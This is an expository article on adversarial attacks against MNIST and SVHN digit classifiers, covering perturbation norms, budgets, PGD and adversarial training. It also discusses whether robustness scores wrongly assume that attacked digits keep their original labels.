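# Ambiguous digits in adversarial attacks on MNIST and SVHN, and what they do to claims of robustness

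## What does a robustness score on digits assume?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes. A digit classifier has ten classes, the digits 0 to 9. An adversarial attack alters an image to make the classifier mislabel it, often by changes too small for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. A robustness score measures how well a classifier withstands such attacks. In its simplest form, it is the percentage of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack. Much of the research on these attacks uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

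"Correctly" here means in agreement with the label that the image had before the attack. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 from MNIST into a 5 by changing 20 of its 784 pixels. A classifier that answers "5" gives the answer a human reader would, but the usual score counts this as a mistake because the label is still 3. The classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues were criticising, which had been trained to resist attacks, still answered "3", and the score counts that as correct.

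### The two data sets

*The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of digits written by Census Bureau employees and high-school students. The original scans were pure black and white. LeCun, Cortes and Burges shrank each digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box and placed its centre of mass in the middle of a 28-by-28 field. Shrinking softened the edges of the strokes, which produced the grey levels. Each pixel has a value from 0 (background) to 255 (ink), and attack studies usually rescale these values to 0–1.

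An MNIST image shows a single digit on a blank background, and few of its pixels are grey. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that over 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

SVHN is messier than MNIST. In *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Netzer, Wang and colleagues cut its images out of Google Street View photographs. The dataset has 73,257 digits for training, 26,032 for testing and 531,131 additional, somewhat easier digits. For the MNIST-like version, they widened the box around each character into a square and resized it to 32 by 32 colour pixels. Each image is labelled with the digit in the middle, but the square often includes parts of neighbouring digits, described on the dataset's official page, *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset*, as "distractors at the sides".

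Fonts, colours and lighting vary widely in SVHN, as does the contrast between a digit and the wall or plate behind it. The characters were 9 to 403 pixels tall in the original photographs. A few of the dataset's creators tested themselves and estimated human accuracy at 98.0%, or about one error in fifty digits without any attack. Most of their errors came from confusing the digit with its background, or from blur and low resolution. They read the crops at original resolution, so people who see only the 32-by-32 version may well do worse.

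### Norms and budgets

To limit an attack, researchers need a measure of how much an image has changed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three measures in common use. The original image $x$ is a list of pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ between 0 and 1, and the perturbation $\delta$ is the list of changes the attacker adds to them.

- The l0 norm, $\|\delta\|_0$, is the number of pixels that change at all.
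- The l2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the Euclidean size of the change.
- The l-infinity norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any one pixel.

The choice of norm can determine which of two changes to an image counts as larger. Switching 20 MNIST pixels from black to white gives an l0 norm of 20, an l2 norm of about 4.5 and an l-infinity norm of 1. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives norms of 784, 8.4 and 0.3. The second change is larger by the l0 and l2 norms but much smaller by the l-infinity norm. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric perfectly matches human perception of similarity, and they leave the search for a better one to others.

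The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) caps the size of the attacker's perturbation $\delta$ in the chosen norm, so that $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$. On MNIST the customary budget is 0.3 in the l-infinity norm. This budget and the standard test both go back to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still uses 0.3 on MNIST, with 8/255 on SVHN. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020) allows 16/255 on SVHN and describes that as typical.

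On the original scale of 255 brightness levels, the attacker may therefore change each MNIST pixel by about 76 levels, but each SVHN pixel by only 8 or 16. MNIST tolerates larger changes because its ink and background differ so much in brightness. Even so, its budget has a ceiling of 0.5, or half the brightness range. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker with a larger budget can turn the whole image a uniform grey and fool any classifier, and they use this to dispute an earlier paper's report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. SVHN has no single ceiling because contrast varies between images. A digit only 30 levels lighter than its wall can disappear within a budget of 16/255 if the attacker darkens the digit and lightens the wall by 15 levels each.

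### How an attack searches

An untargeted attack looks for any wrong answer. A targeted attack looks for one chosen wrong answer, the target class $t$; the class of the image before the attack is the source class. Experimenters may draw the target at random from the nine wrong digits, or try all nine and report the easiest or the hardest. Carlini and Wagner write the targeted attack as a minimisation problem, where $f$ is the classifier:

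$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = t \quad \text{and} \quad 0 \le x_i + \delta_i \le 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

In words: find the smallest change that makes the classifier output the target class and still leaves a valid image. The condition $f(x+\delta)=t$ is hard for standard optimisation methods to handle directly, so Carlini and Wagner replace it with a penalty. Let $Z_i$ be the raw score that the network gives to class $i$ before it converts the scores to probabilities. The penalty

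$$g(x+\delta) = \max\Bigl(0,\ \max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta)\Bigr)$$

falls to zero once the target class has the highest score. The attack then minimises $\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot g(x+\delta)$, and a binary search finds the smallest constant $c$ that still produces the target answer.

This problem places no condition on what the image shows. If the smallest change that yields the answer "5" also turns the image into a 5, that image is still the solution. This rarely happened in 2016. On an ordinary MNIST network, almost all the images from Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack looked the same as the originals, because the change needed to alter such a network's answer is much smaller than the change needed to alter the digit.

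Most robustness tests now fix the budget in advance and search for adversarial examples within it. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which needs full access to the network. It uses the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which grows as the network with parameters $\theta$ assigns less probability to the label $y$ for the image $x$. The untargeted version runs as follows.

1. Add random noise to the original image, within the budget.
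2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign at each pixel tells whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has moved further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value or has left the valid range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

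With $x^{k}$ for the image after $k$ steps and $\Pi$ for the projection, one round is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\bigl(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y))\bigr).$$

For a targeted attack, the target $t$ replaces $y$ and the plus sign becomes a minus, so each step lowers the loss for the target class. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues take 40 steps of size 0.01. Because the search can stall at a poor solution, they repeat it from up to 20 random starting points.

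### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Ideally, a robustness score would give the probability that the classifier holds firm against every permitted change:

$$A_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr\bigl(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\bigr),$$

where $x$ is a randomly drawn image and $y$ its label. Nobody can try every $\delta$. What studies report as robust accuracy is the share of $n$ test images that keep their original label under the strongest attack tried:

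$$\hat{A}_\varepsilon(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl\{f(x^{(j)}+\delta^{(j)}) = y^{(j)}\bigr\},$$

where $\delta^{(j)}$ is the perturbation that the attack found for image $j$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. As *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes, this figure is an upper bound, because a better attack may yet turn up and lower it.

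The best-known way to raise the score is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images. Mądry and colleagues express it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl(\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Bigr).$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the permitted change that most increases the classifier's loss. The trainer handles the outer minimization by choosing parameters that keep the average of these worst losses low. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, updates the network on the perturbed images with their original labels, and attacks the updated network in the next round. This procedure has changed little. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses seven PGD steps and a budget of 8/255 for its adversarially trained models, including those for SVHN.

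In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tested a network on MNIST. After ordinary training, it scored 99.2% on clean images but 6.4% under a one-step gradient attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). After adversarial training, it did far better under attack, as these figures for a budget of 0.3 show.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM, one step | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
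| Targeted attack, 40 steps | 92.7% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

The "more than 89%" in the paper's introduction comes from the last row. Extra steps and restarts alone lowered the score from 93.2% to 89.3%, which is possible because the score from any one attack is only an upper bound on robustness.

It is less clear what the network had learned. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that those 3 acted as thresholds, passing on only pixels above a certain brightness. On near-binary images, thresholding can block much of an attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* notes that if every pixel is rounded to 0 or 1, a budget of 0.3 can alter at most about 6% of the rounded pixels. It reports at most 11.4% error under a multi-step gradient attack for an ordinary network with rounded inputs. This is hard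 to reconcile with an earlier result from Mądry and colleagues, who tried to build their network's tricks in by hand and found that PGD defeated the result on every test image. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) argues that the trained network does little better than such rounding and remains easy to fool under the l0 and l2 norms. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST for their 2020 study because it was then the only vision task on which anyone had achieved robustness at substantial budgets.

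### Certified accuracy

Attacks can only fail to find a mistake. For some networks researchers can instead prove that no mistake exists, by a mathematical argument that covers all the images within the budget at once. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which such a proof succeeds:

$$C_\varepsilon(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl\{f(x^{(j)}) = y^{(j)} \ \text{and, provably, } f(x^{(j)}+\delta) = f(x^{(j)}) \text{ for all } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\bigr\}.$$

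On a given test set, the ideal score lies between two measurable scores, with certified accuracy as the lower bound and robust accuracy as the upper bound. Tramèr and colleagues discuss an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. For 87% of the test images, the classifier provably keeps outputting the test-set label when each pixel changes by up to 0.4, so no future attack can lower this number. But the proof covers only the classifier's output, not which digit a person would see.

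### The premise about labels

Each of these formulas compares the classifier's answer on the altered image with $y$, the label of the image before the alteration. The comparison is fair only if the label still applies. With $\mathcal{O}(x)$ for the label that people would give to an image, the premise is

$$\mathcal{O}(x+\delta) = \mathcal{O}(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon.$$

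A robustness score assumes that every image within the perturbation budget keeps its original label. Tramèr and colleagues state this as the assumption behind the usual definition of an adversarial example, but most papers leave it unstated.

In some artificial problems, a researcher can guarantee that a perturbation preserves the true answer. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) studies a setting in which the answer depends on a single direction in the input space, so any perturbation at right angles to that direction leaves the answer exactly the same. It notes in a footnote that this condition is often informal in classification. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) makes the condition part of its definition, so a perturbation that changes the true label cannot count as adversarial. But applying that definition to a digit requires knowing the true label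 of the altered image, and there is no formula for deciding whether an image is a 5.

Researchers use the budget in place of that knowledge. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) write that researchers keep epsilon small to ensure that attacked images look unchanged. They consider this sufficient for standard attacks on ordinary convolutional networks, the common design for image classifiers, but not for the network they were testing. Mądry and colleagues had already reported in 2017 that their MNIST network kept quite good accuracy under l2 changes as large as 4.5, but that changes of this size could also confuse a person, which leaves the right answer on those images uncertain. In their 2020 paper, Qin and colleagues concede that their scores up to that point had "implicitly assumed all adversarial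 attacks still resemble the initial class", and that the assumption "may not be true in practice".

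## When is a misclassified digit a real failure?

In the plainest sense, a classifier fails on an attacked digit when it gives the wrong answer for the image it receives. Tramèr and colleagues take this as the broadest definition of an adversarial example: any image $x'$ that someone has made so that

$$f(x') \neq \mathcal{O}(x').$$

Tramèr and colleagues use the term "labelling oracle", written $\mathcal{O}$, for people's reading of an image. That reading can be one of the ten digits or $\bot$, meaning "no digit". The definition is hard to use because a person has to look at the altered images, and a PGD attack with 100 steps and 20 starts generates 2,000 of them for each original.

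Most studies therefore use a substitute criterion that doesn't require anyone to re-examine the perturbed image. They count an attack as successful if it changes the classifier's prediction while keeping the perturbation within the budget: $f(x') \neq f(x)$ with $\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon$.

### What to compare the answer with

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare $f(x')$ with.

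- Prediction change: the classifier's own answer to the original image, $f(x)$.
- Corrupted instance: the true label of the original image, $\mathcal{O}(x)$.
- Error region: the true label of the altered image, $\mathcal{O}(x')$.

Robust accuracy uses the corrupted-instance definition. In the earlier example, where changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, a classifier that labels both images "3" passes under the first two definitions but fails under the error-region one. These results are reversed for a classifier that switches from "3" to "5".

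All three agree if the classifier labels the original correctly and no perturbation within the budget changes the true label. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity". When that condition fails, the substitutes can make a classifier look worse or better than it is.

Even a perfect classifier can fail under some definitions of robustness. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case in which the inputs are strings of bits and the true label depends on whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of 1s. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label. If the attacker may flip one bit, the true rule therefore fails on every input under the corrupted-instance definition, although it never fails under the error-region definition.

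Diochnos and colleagues give an example of the opposite error, using rules of the form "answer yes if all of these bits are 1". Suppose the true rule involves 5 bits and a learned rule involves 100. For a random input, an attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, so the rule looks very robust. By their formula, however, at most 6 flips are enough to reach an input on which the learned rule is wrong.

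Gourdeau and colleagues also point out that, once the budget is large enough, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can meet the corrupted-instance definition. On MNIST this happens at an l-infinity budget of 0.5, because a 3 and a 5 can then both be turned into the same uniform grey square, which a classifier would have to label as both digits.

### Sensitivity and invariance

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adversarial example. Both start from an image $x$ that the classifier labels correctly and stay within the budget.

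- A sensitivity-based adversarial example changes the classifier's answer: $f(x') \neq f(x)$.
- An invariance-based adversarial example changes the digit while the classifier keeps its old answer: $f(x') = f(x)$, but $\mathcal{O}(x') \neq \mathcal{O}(x)$ and $\mathcal{O}(x') \neq \bot$.

The sensitivity-based kind is the usual adversarial example. In the invariance-based kind, the condition $\mathcal{O}(x') \neq \bot$ requires people to see a different digit, so a scribble that the classifier still labels 3 does not count. Jacobsen and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2019, allowed changes of any size. Tramèr and colleagues add the budget because the attack is trivial without it. To find a changed 8 that the classifier still labels 8, an attacker could submit any ordinary digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8.

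Whether a budget leaves room for invariance-based examples depends on the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation. For an image $x$ with label $y$, Tramèr and colleagues define it as

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\bigl\{\|\delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\bigr\}.$$

$\varepsilon^*(x)$ is the distance from the image $x$ to the nearest image of a different digit, and it depends on both the image and the norm. For the 3 in the example, it is at most 20 in the $\ell_0$ norm. If the budget is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, no permitted change produces another digit.

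A budget below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ rules out changing a 3 into another digit, but it does not ensure that the 3 stays legible. The minimum that defines $\varepsilon^*(x)$ excludes images that show no digit, and a smudged or half-erased 3 may be closer to the original than the nearest 5 is.

### Why distance is a poor guide to meaning

A researcher who knew $\varepsilon^*(x)$ for every image could set each budget just below it. That would exclude changes that turn one digit into another, but it would also exclude many large, harmless changes. For example, moving a handwritten 3 two pixels to the side alters far more than 20 pixels but leaves it a 3.

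Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image with the same label as $x$ is closer to $x$ than every image with a different label:

$$\mathcal{O}(x_1) = \mathcal{O}(x) \neq \mathcal{O}(x_2) \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2).$$

The shifted 3 and the 20-pixel 5 break this rule for the l0 norm. With any such misalignment, every choice of budget leaves at least one of two problems. If the budget is below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the test does not cover the shifted 3, and a classifier that passes may still misclassify it. If the budget is large enough to cover the shifted 3, it also covers the 5, and a classifier that passes has to label that 5 as a 3.

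The same thing happens with photographs. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* compares two changes to a picture of a rose hip that have the same l-infinity size. One is random noise, which leaves the fruit recognisable, and the other turns the image into a picture of a different class. The paper concludes that perfect robust accuracy under such norms "might be neither achievable nor desirable".

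The obvious remedy is a better distance measure, but a perfectly aligned one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues prove this by showing how to turn each into the other.

1. Suppose that an aligned distance exists. Choose one labelled image of each digit, ten in all. To classify a new image, find the nearest of the ten and copy its label. Alignment guarantees that the example showing the same digit is closer than the other nine, so this nearest-neighbour classifier never makes a mistake.
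2. Suppose instead that a perfect classifier exists. Let the distance between two images be 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not. This distance is aligned.

The lemma shows that anyone who had an aligned distance would already have solved digit recognition, even under adversarial attack. It does not show that such a distance is impossible. Distances learned by neural networks do not avoid the problem, since *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* reports that all of them are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attack.

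A robustness test can still be useful when alignment is imperfect, though. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, prove that training for robustness under the usual definition still leads to the most accurate classifier possible if practically no image in the data lies within $\varepsilon$ of an image with a different true label. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) treats such a margin as a strong assumption. For MNIST and SVHN, people can at least check it by looking at the images that attacks within the customary budgets produce.

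### A grid of outcomes

Suggala and colleagues also propose a stricter definition, which needs no margin. They compare the classifier with a "base classifier", which for images is human vision. A perturbation is adversarial only if the base classifier gives the original and altered images the same label, and the classifier under test gives that label to the original but not to the altered image. This definition removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness that earlier work had found unavoidable, provided that the human labels are the best possible ones.

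Under this definition, from Suggala and colleagues, no answer counts as an adversarial error once the digit has changed. The error-region definition, from Diochnos and colleagues, requires the classifier to give the new digit. If a 3 becomes a 5 and the classifier still answers 3, it has made an adversarial error only under the second definition. Recording both the classifier's answer and people's reading helps keep these cases apart. For a targeted attack, the combinations are as follows.

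| People read the altered image as | Classifier answers with the target class | Classifier answers with the source class |
|---|---|---|
| the source class | genuine failure | correct resistance |
| the target class | deflected attack | invariance error |
| no agreement | undecidable | undecidable |

The term "deflected attack" comes from Qin and colleagues, whose SVHN results appear in a later section. An invariance error is an error caused by an invariance-based adversarial example.

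Robust accuracy depends only on the classifier's answer, not on which digit people see. An image lowers the score if the classifier assigns it the target class and raises the score if the classifier keeps the source class. Deflected attacks therefore make a classifier look weaker than it is, because people also see the target digit. Invariance errors make it look stronger, because the classifier keeps the source class when people see the target digit. Undecidable images also raise or lower the score, even though nobody can tell whether the classifier's answer is right.

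Images also belong in the bottom row if people agree that they show no digit, because none of the classifier's ten classes is correct for them. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) similarly gives "nonrelevant" inputs a third ground-truth value, and under its definition an altered input can be an adversarial example only if it keeps its original, relevant class.

The grid leaves out the case where an attack meant to turn a 3 into a 5 produces an image that people read as an 8. In that case, 3 and 5 are both wrong answers.

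### The original label or a fresh one

Somebody has to look at the altered images to fill in the rows of the grid. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) instead count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label that people gave to the clean image. They assume that small changes cannot alter the true class.

Their first reason is that they wanted to find out whether adversarial images can fool people, which would be impossible if the truth were whatever people answer. On some tasks the truth plainly doesn't depend on people's answers, such as whether a number is prime. Their second reason is that an altered image is no longer a photograph of a real scene, and they find it "philosophically difficult" to say what class such an image has.

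Their experiment gives the first reason some support. They showed images very briefly to 38 people, who had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. In one condition neither answer was right. For example, the image might show an airplane, altered to make classifiers answer "dog". People picked the attacker's class more often than chance. Labels collected after such brief viewing would partly reflect the attack's effect on people.

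That is a reason to give labellers enough time. Elsayed and colleagues themselves kept their changes small enough to preserve the class "as judged by a no-limit human", meaning a person with unlimited viewing time, so their use of the original label depended on someone having looked at altered images. Diochnos and colleagues are less sure that the images were clear, and consider "I do not know" a very plausible answer to them.

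The second reason raises the question of what could make a label true for an image that nobody wrote or photographed. One possible answer is the image's history. An MNIST label records which digit somebody wrote, and an SVHN label records the number on a house. Under the corrupted-instance definition, as Diochnos and colleagues describe it, the classifier must recover the original's label from a damaged copy. This is sensible for a machine that reads addresses. But once an attacker has turned the 3 into a clear 5, a person would fail too, so we learn little about the classifier from its failure.

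The other candidate for the correct label is how people read the altered image. People can be wrong about what animal a photograph shows. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) includes a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog, and the animal is one or the other regardless of how it looks. Digits, however, are signs that people invented to be read. If nobody wrote the altered image, it is hard to see what could make it a 5 other than that people read it as one.

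Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, rely on human readings alone to decide what an image shows. They propose a contest in which attackers may submit any image of a bird or a bicycle. The image need not be based on an existing one, so there is no original label to use. An attack succeeds only if all the human judges agree that the image unambiguously shows one class and if the classifier confidently names the other. Judges may answer "ambiguous / not obvious". The classifier may abstain, but it must reach 80% accuracy on a private set of clean images so that it can't abstain on everything.

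Other researchers alter existing images and ask people about both the original and the altered version. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three members of the research group labelled 2,629 altered images that had fooled a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also labelled the clean version of each image, so that the labellers' ordinary mistakes could be separated from the effect of the attack. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) offers labellers "something else" and "It is unclear what this image shows" as separate answers, which distinguishes an image that has changed class from one that no longer has a recognisable class.

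The objections to relabelling altered images are mostly practical. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls the error-region definition "typically not measurable", because altered images usually come without labels. The training data cannot supply those labels either. Gourdeau and colleagues imagine data in which the first two bits of every input are equal. Such data cannot show whether the true label copies the first bit or the second, but the two rules give different answers once an attacker flips one of those bits. MNIST has a similar gap, since its neat, centred digits do not show how people would read a digit with 20 altered pixels. Even if people are available to label altered images, they can judge only those an attack has found, not every image within the attack's limits.

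*Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations* describes three ways to deal with changes that might alter an image's class. Researchers can use only changes that cannot alter it, which is very limiting. They can pay people to label the results. Or they can keep the changes small and accept that some labels will be wrong, which is reasonable for tiny changes but becomes risky as the changes grow.

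Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often labels become wrong when changes to an image are not tiny. They ran five tools that generate test images to make a classifier fail, and collected 100 images per tool for each digit data set, all meant to show a 5. Some tools alter pixels directly, while others use a generative network or a vector drawing of the digit, which lets them change an image more than an attack within a norm budget can. Two crowd workers saw each image and chose a digit or "Not a handwritten digit/house number".

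Riccio and Tonella distinguish between whether an image is valid, meaning that people can recognise a digit in it, and whether it still shows the original digit. They tested Sinvad, a tool that alters the internal code from which a generative network produces an image. People judged 90% of its SVHN images valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed the original digit, a 5. Across the five tools, an average of 38% of the valid SVHN images kept their label. If the original label is treated as correct, all the rest would count as classifier failures, including any that the classifier labelled the same way people did.

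### When people disagree

Riccio and Tonella discarded every image on which one worker saw a digit and the other did not. This removed 1 to 7 of each tool's 100 MNIST images, but 24 to 32 of its 100 SVHN images. Brown and colleagues also exclude any image on which the judges are not unanimous. This matters little in their contest, because a single clear image is enough to defeat a classifier. But a percentage score calculated after discarding a quarter or more of the images holds only for the easier ones.

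In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) treat disagreement about a label as a fact about the image rather than as noise that justifies discarding it. They give each image $x$ a probability $P(c \mid x)$ for every class $c$, and call the image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero. An invalid image has no true label, and a mislabelled image has a label whose probability is zero. They also warn against confusing ambiguity with a classifier's uncertainty, since a poorly trained classifier may be uncertain about a digit that is clear to everyone.

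Ambiguous digits occur without any attacker, though they are rare. Weiss and colleagues took the 300 MNIST test images about which a classifier was least certain and picked the 18 that seemed most ambiguous to them. They considered only a few of those 18 clearly ambiguous.

If some images have no single correct label, even the best possible classifier must make some errors. This minimum error rate is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun argue that it grows with the perturbation budget, because the neighbourhoods of different classes begin to overlap. They calculate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the best result by 2023 was 62.84%. But they give every altered image the label of its original. The limit may partly result from that choice of label, as in the odd-or-even example, where the true rule gets the worst possible score.

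Careless labellers would disagree about clean images as well as altered ones, so comparing the two helps separate carelessness from ambiguity. In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, people were unanimous on 98 of 100 unaltered MNIST digits, but they did not reach the required 70% agreement on 18 of 100 digits altered under the l0 norm. Most of that disagreement must therefore come from the images. With only two labellers per image, as in Riccio and Tonella's study, one careless answer can't be distinguished from a real disagreement.

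Real disagreement is therefore better treated as a third kind of answer. If half the labellers see a 3 and half see a 5, a classifier that gives either answer has reasonable support. An answer of 8 would still be wrong if nobody sees an 8.

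## How does a targeted attack turn one digit into another?

To make a handwritten 3 look like a 5, an attack must fade the strokes that belong only to the 3 and add those that belong only to the 5. The perturbation budget and the contrast of the original image limit both changes. Many networks change their prediction in response to noise that nobody would read as a digit, so whether the attack needs these changes depends on the classifier.

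### Two digits in one MNIST image

Take two purely black-and-white digits, a source image $x$ and an image $t$ of the target digit. Under an l-infinity budget $\varepsilon$, the permitted image closest to $t$ has the pixels

$$x'_i = x_i + \max\bigl(-\varepsilon,\ \min(\varepsilon,\ t_i - x_i)\bigr).$$

Pixels in strokes found only in the source fall from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$, and those in strokes found only in the target rise from 0 to $\varepsilon$. Pixels in shared strokes stay at 1, and the background stays at 0.

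| Budget | Strokes only in the source | Strokes only in the target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Grey strokes at 0.3 or 0.4 are visible on a black background, so a person sees two superimposed digits, one fainter than the other. At 0.5 the two are equally bright, and a person can't tell from the image which was the original.

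A classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 removes the second digit completely. For any budget below 0.5, $1-\varepsilon$ is above the threshold and $\varepsilon$ is below it, so rounding returns the source's strokes to 1 and the target's strokes to 0. The network then receives the original 3, pixel for pixel, and its answer cannot change. This counts as a success in robust accuracy even at a budget of 0.45, where the two sets of strokes have brightness 0.55 and 0.45 and a person could hardly choose between them.

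Real MNIST digits have some grey pixels, so rounding does not undo every change. But most of the grey pixels lie along the edges of existing strokes, so changing them thickens or thins a stroke and does not draw a new one. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that this protection can also remove differences that matter. An image of a 1 and an image of a 4 can look completely different to a person but become identical after rounding at 0.5, and the classifier then has to give both the same label.

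Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, attacked classifiers by superimposing digits, a method that needs no gradients. For each test image, they pulled every image in the test set into the permitted range around it, using the formula above for the l-infinity norm, and had the classifier label each result. At a budget of 0.3, this lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network to 90.6%, so on about nine images in ten, no superimposed test digit changed the network's label.

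The brightness thresholds in this network's first layer help explain why. Mądry and colleagues write them as $\max(0, \alpha x - \beta)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) describes a hand-built version with two filters, $\max(0, x-\varepsilon)$ and $\max(0, x-(1-\varepsilon))$. At a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the first filter gives 0.4 for a source stroke at 0.7 and 0 for a target stroke at 0.3, and the second gives 0 for both, so the target digit disappears in the first layer. These filters increased l-infinity robustness at every training budget and training-set size in the experiment, although a version that Mądry and colleagues built by hand had failed.

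### Faint strokes in SVHN

An SVHN digit rarely stands out from its background as sharply as white ink on black. Let $c$ be the contrast of a digit, meaning the difference in brightness between its strokes and the wall behind them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the digit is lighter than the wall. The attacker can darken the source's strokes by $\varepsilon$ and lighten the places where the target's strokes should go by $\varepsilon$. The source's strokes are then brighter than the target's by

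$$c - 2\varepsilon.$$

On MNIST, where $c = 1$, this gives the differences of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in the table. On SVHN the difference can be negative, which means the target's strokes come out brighter than the source's.

When $c \le 2\varepsilon$, the attacker can also erase the source digit by bringing the stroke and the wall to the same brightness. This limit is a contrast of about 0.063 (16 of the 255 brightness levels) at a budget of 8/255, and about 0.125 (32 levels) at 16/255.

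Erasing one digit limits how strongly an attacker can draw another. If the old digit has contrast $c$ and must disappear completely, the new one can have a contrast of at most $2\varepsilon - c$. With a budget of 16 levels, an attacker can replace a digit that stands out by 10 levels with one that stands out by 22. If the old digit stands out by 32 levels, erasing it completely leaves only a blank wall, which people would presumably label "no digit". Between these extremes, the attacker can leave a faint trace of the old digit beside a faint new one.

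This arithmetic applies to each colour channel separately and assumes an evenly lit wall. Real photographs also contain shadows, blur and parts of neighbouring digits, and an attacker may be able to strengthen one of these instead of drawing a new stroke.

### How far apart the classes are

Another way to judge a budget is to measure how far apart images of different digits are. If the l-infinity distance between two differently labelled images is at most $2\varepsilon$, an attacker can turn them into the same image by moving each one halfway to the other. No classifier can give that shared image both original labels. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each training image, and from each test image, to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distances they found are as follows.

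| Data set | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image | $2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.6 at a budget of 0.3; 0.8 at 0.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.063 at 8/255; 0.125 at 16/255 |

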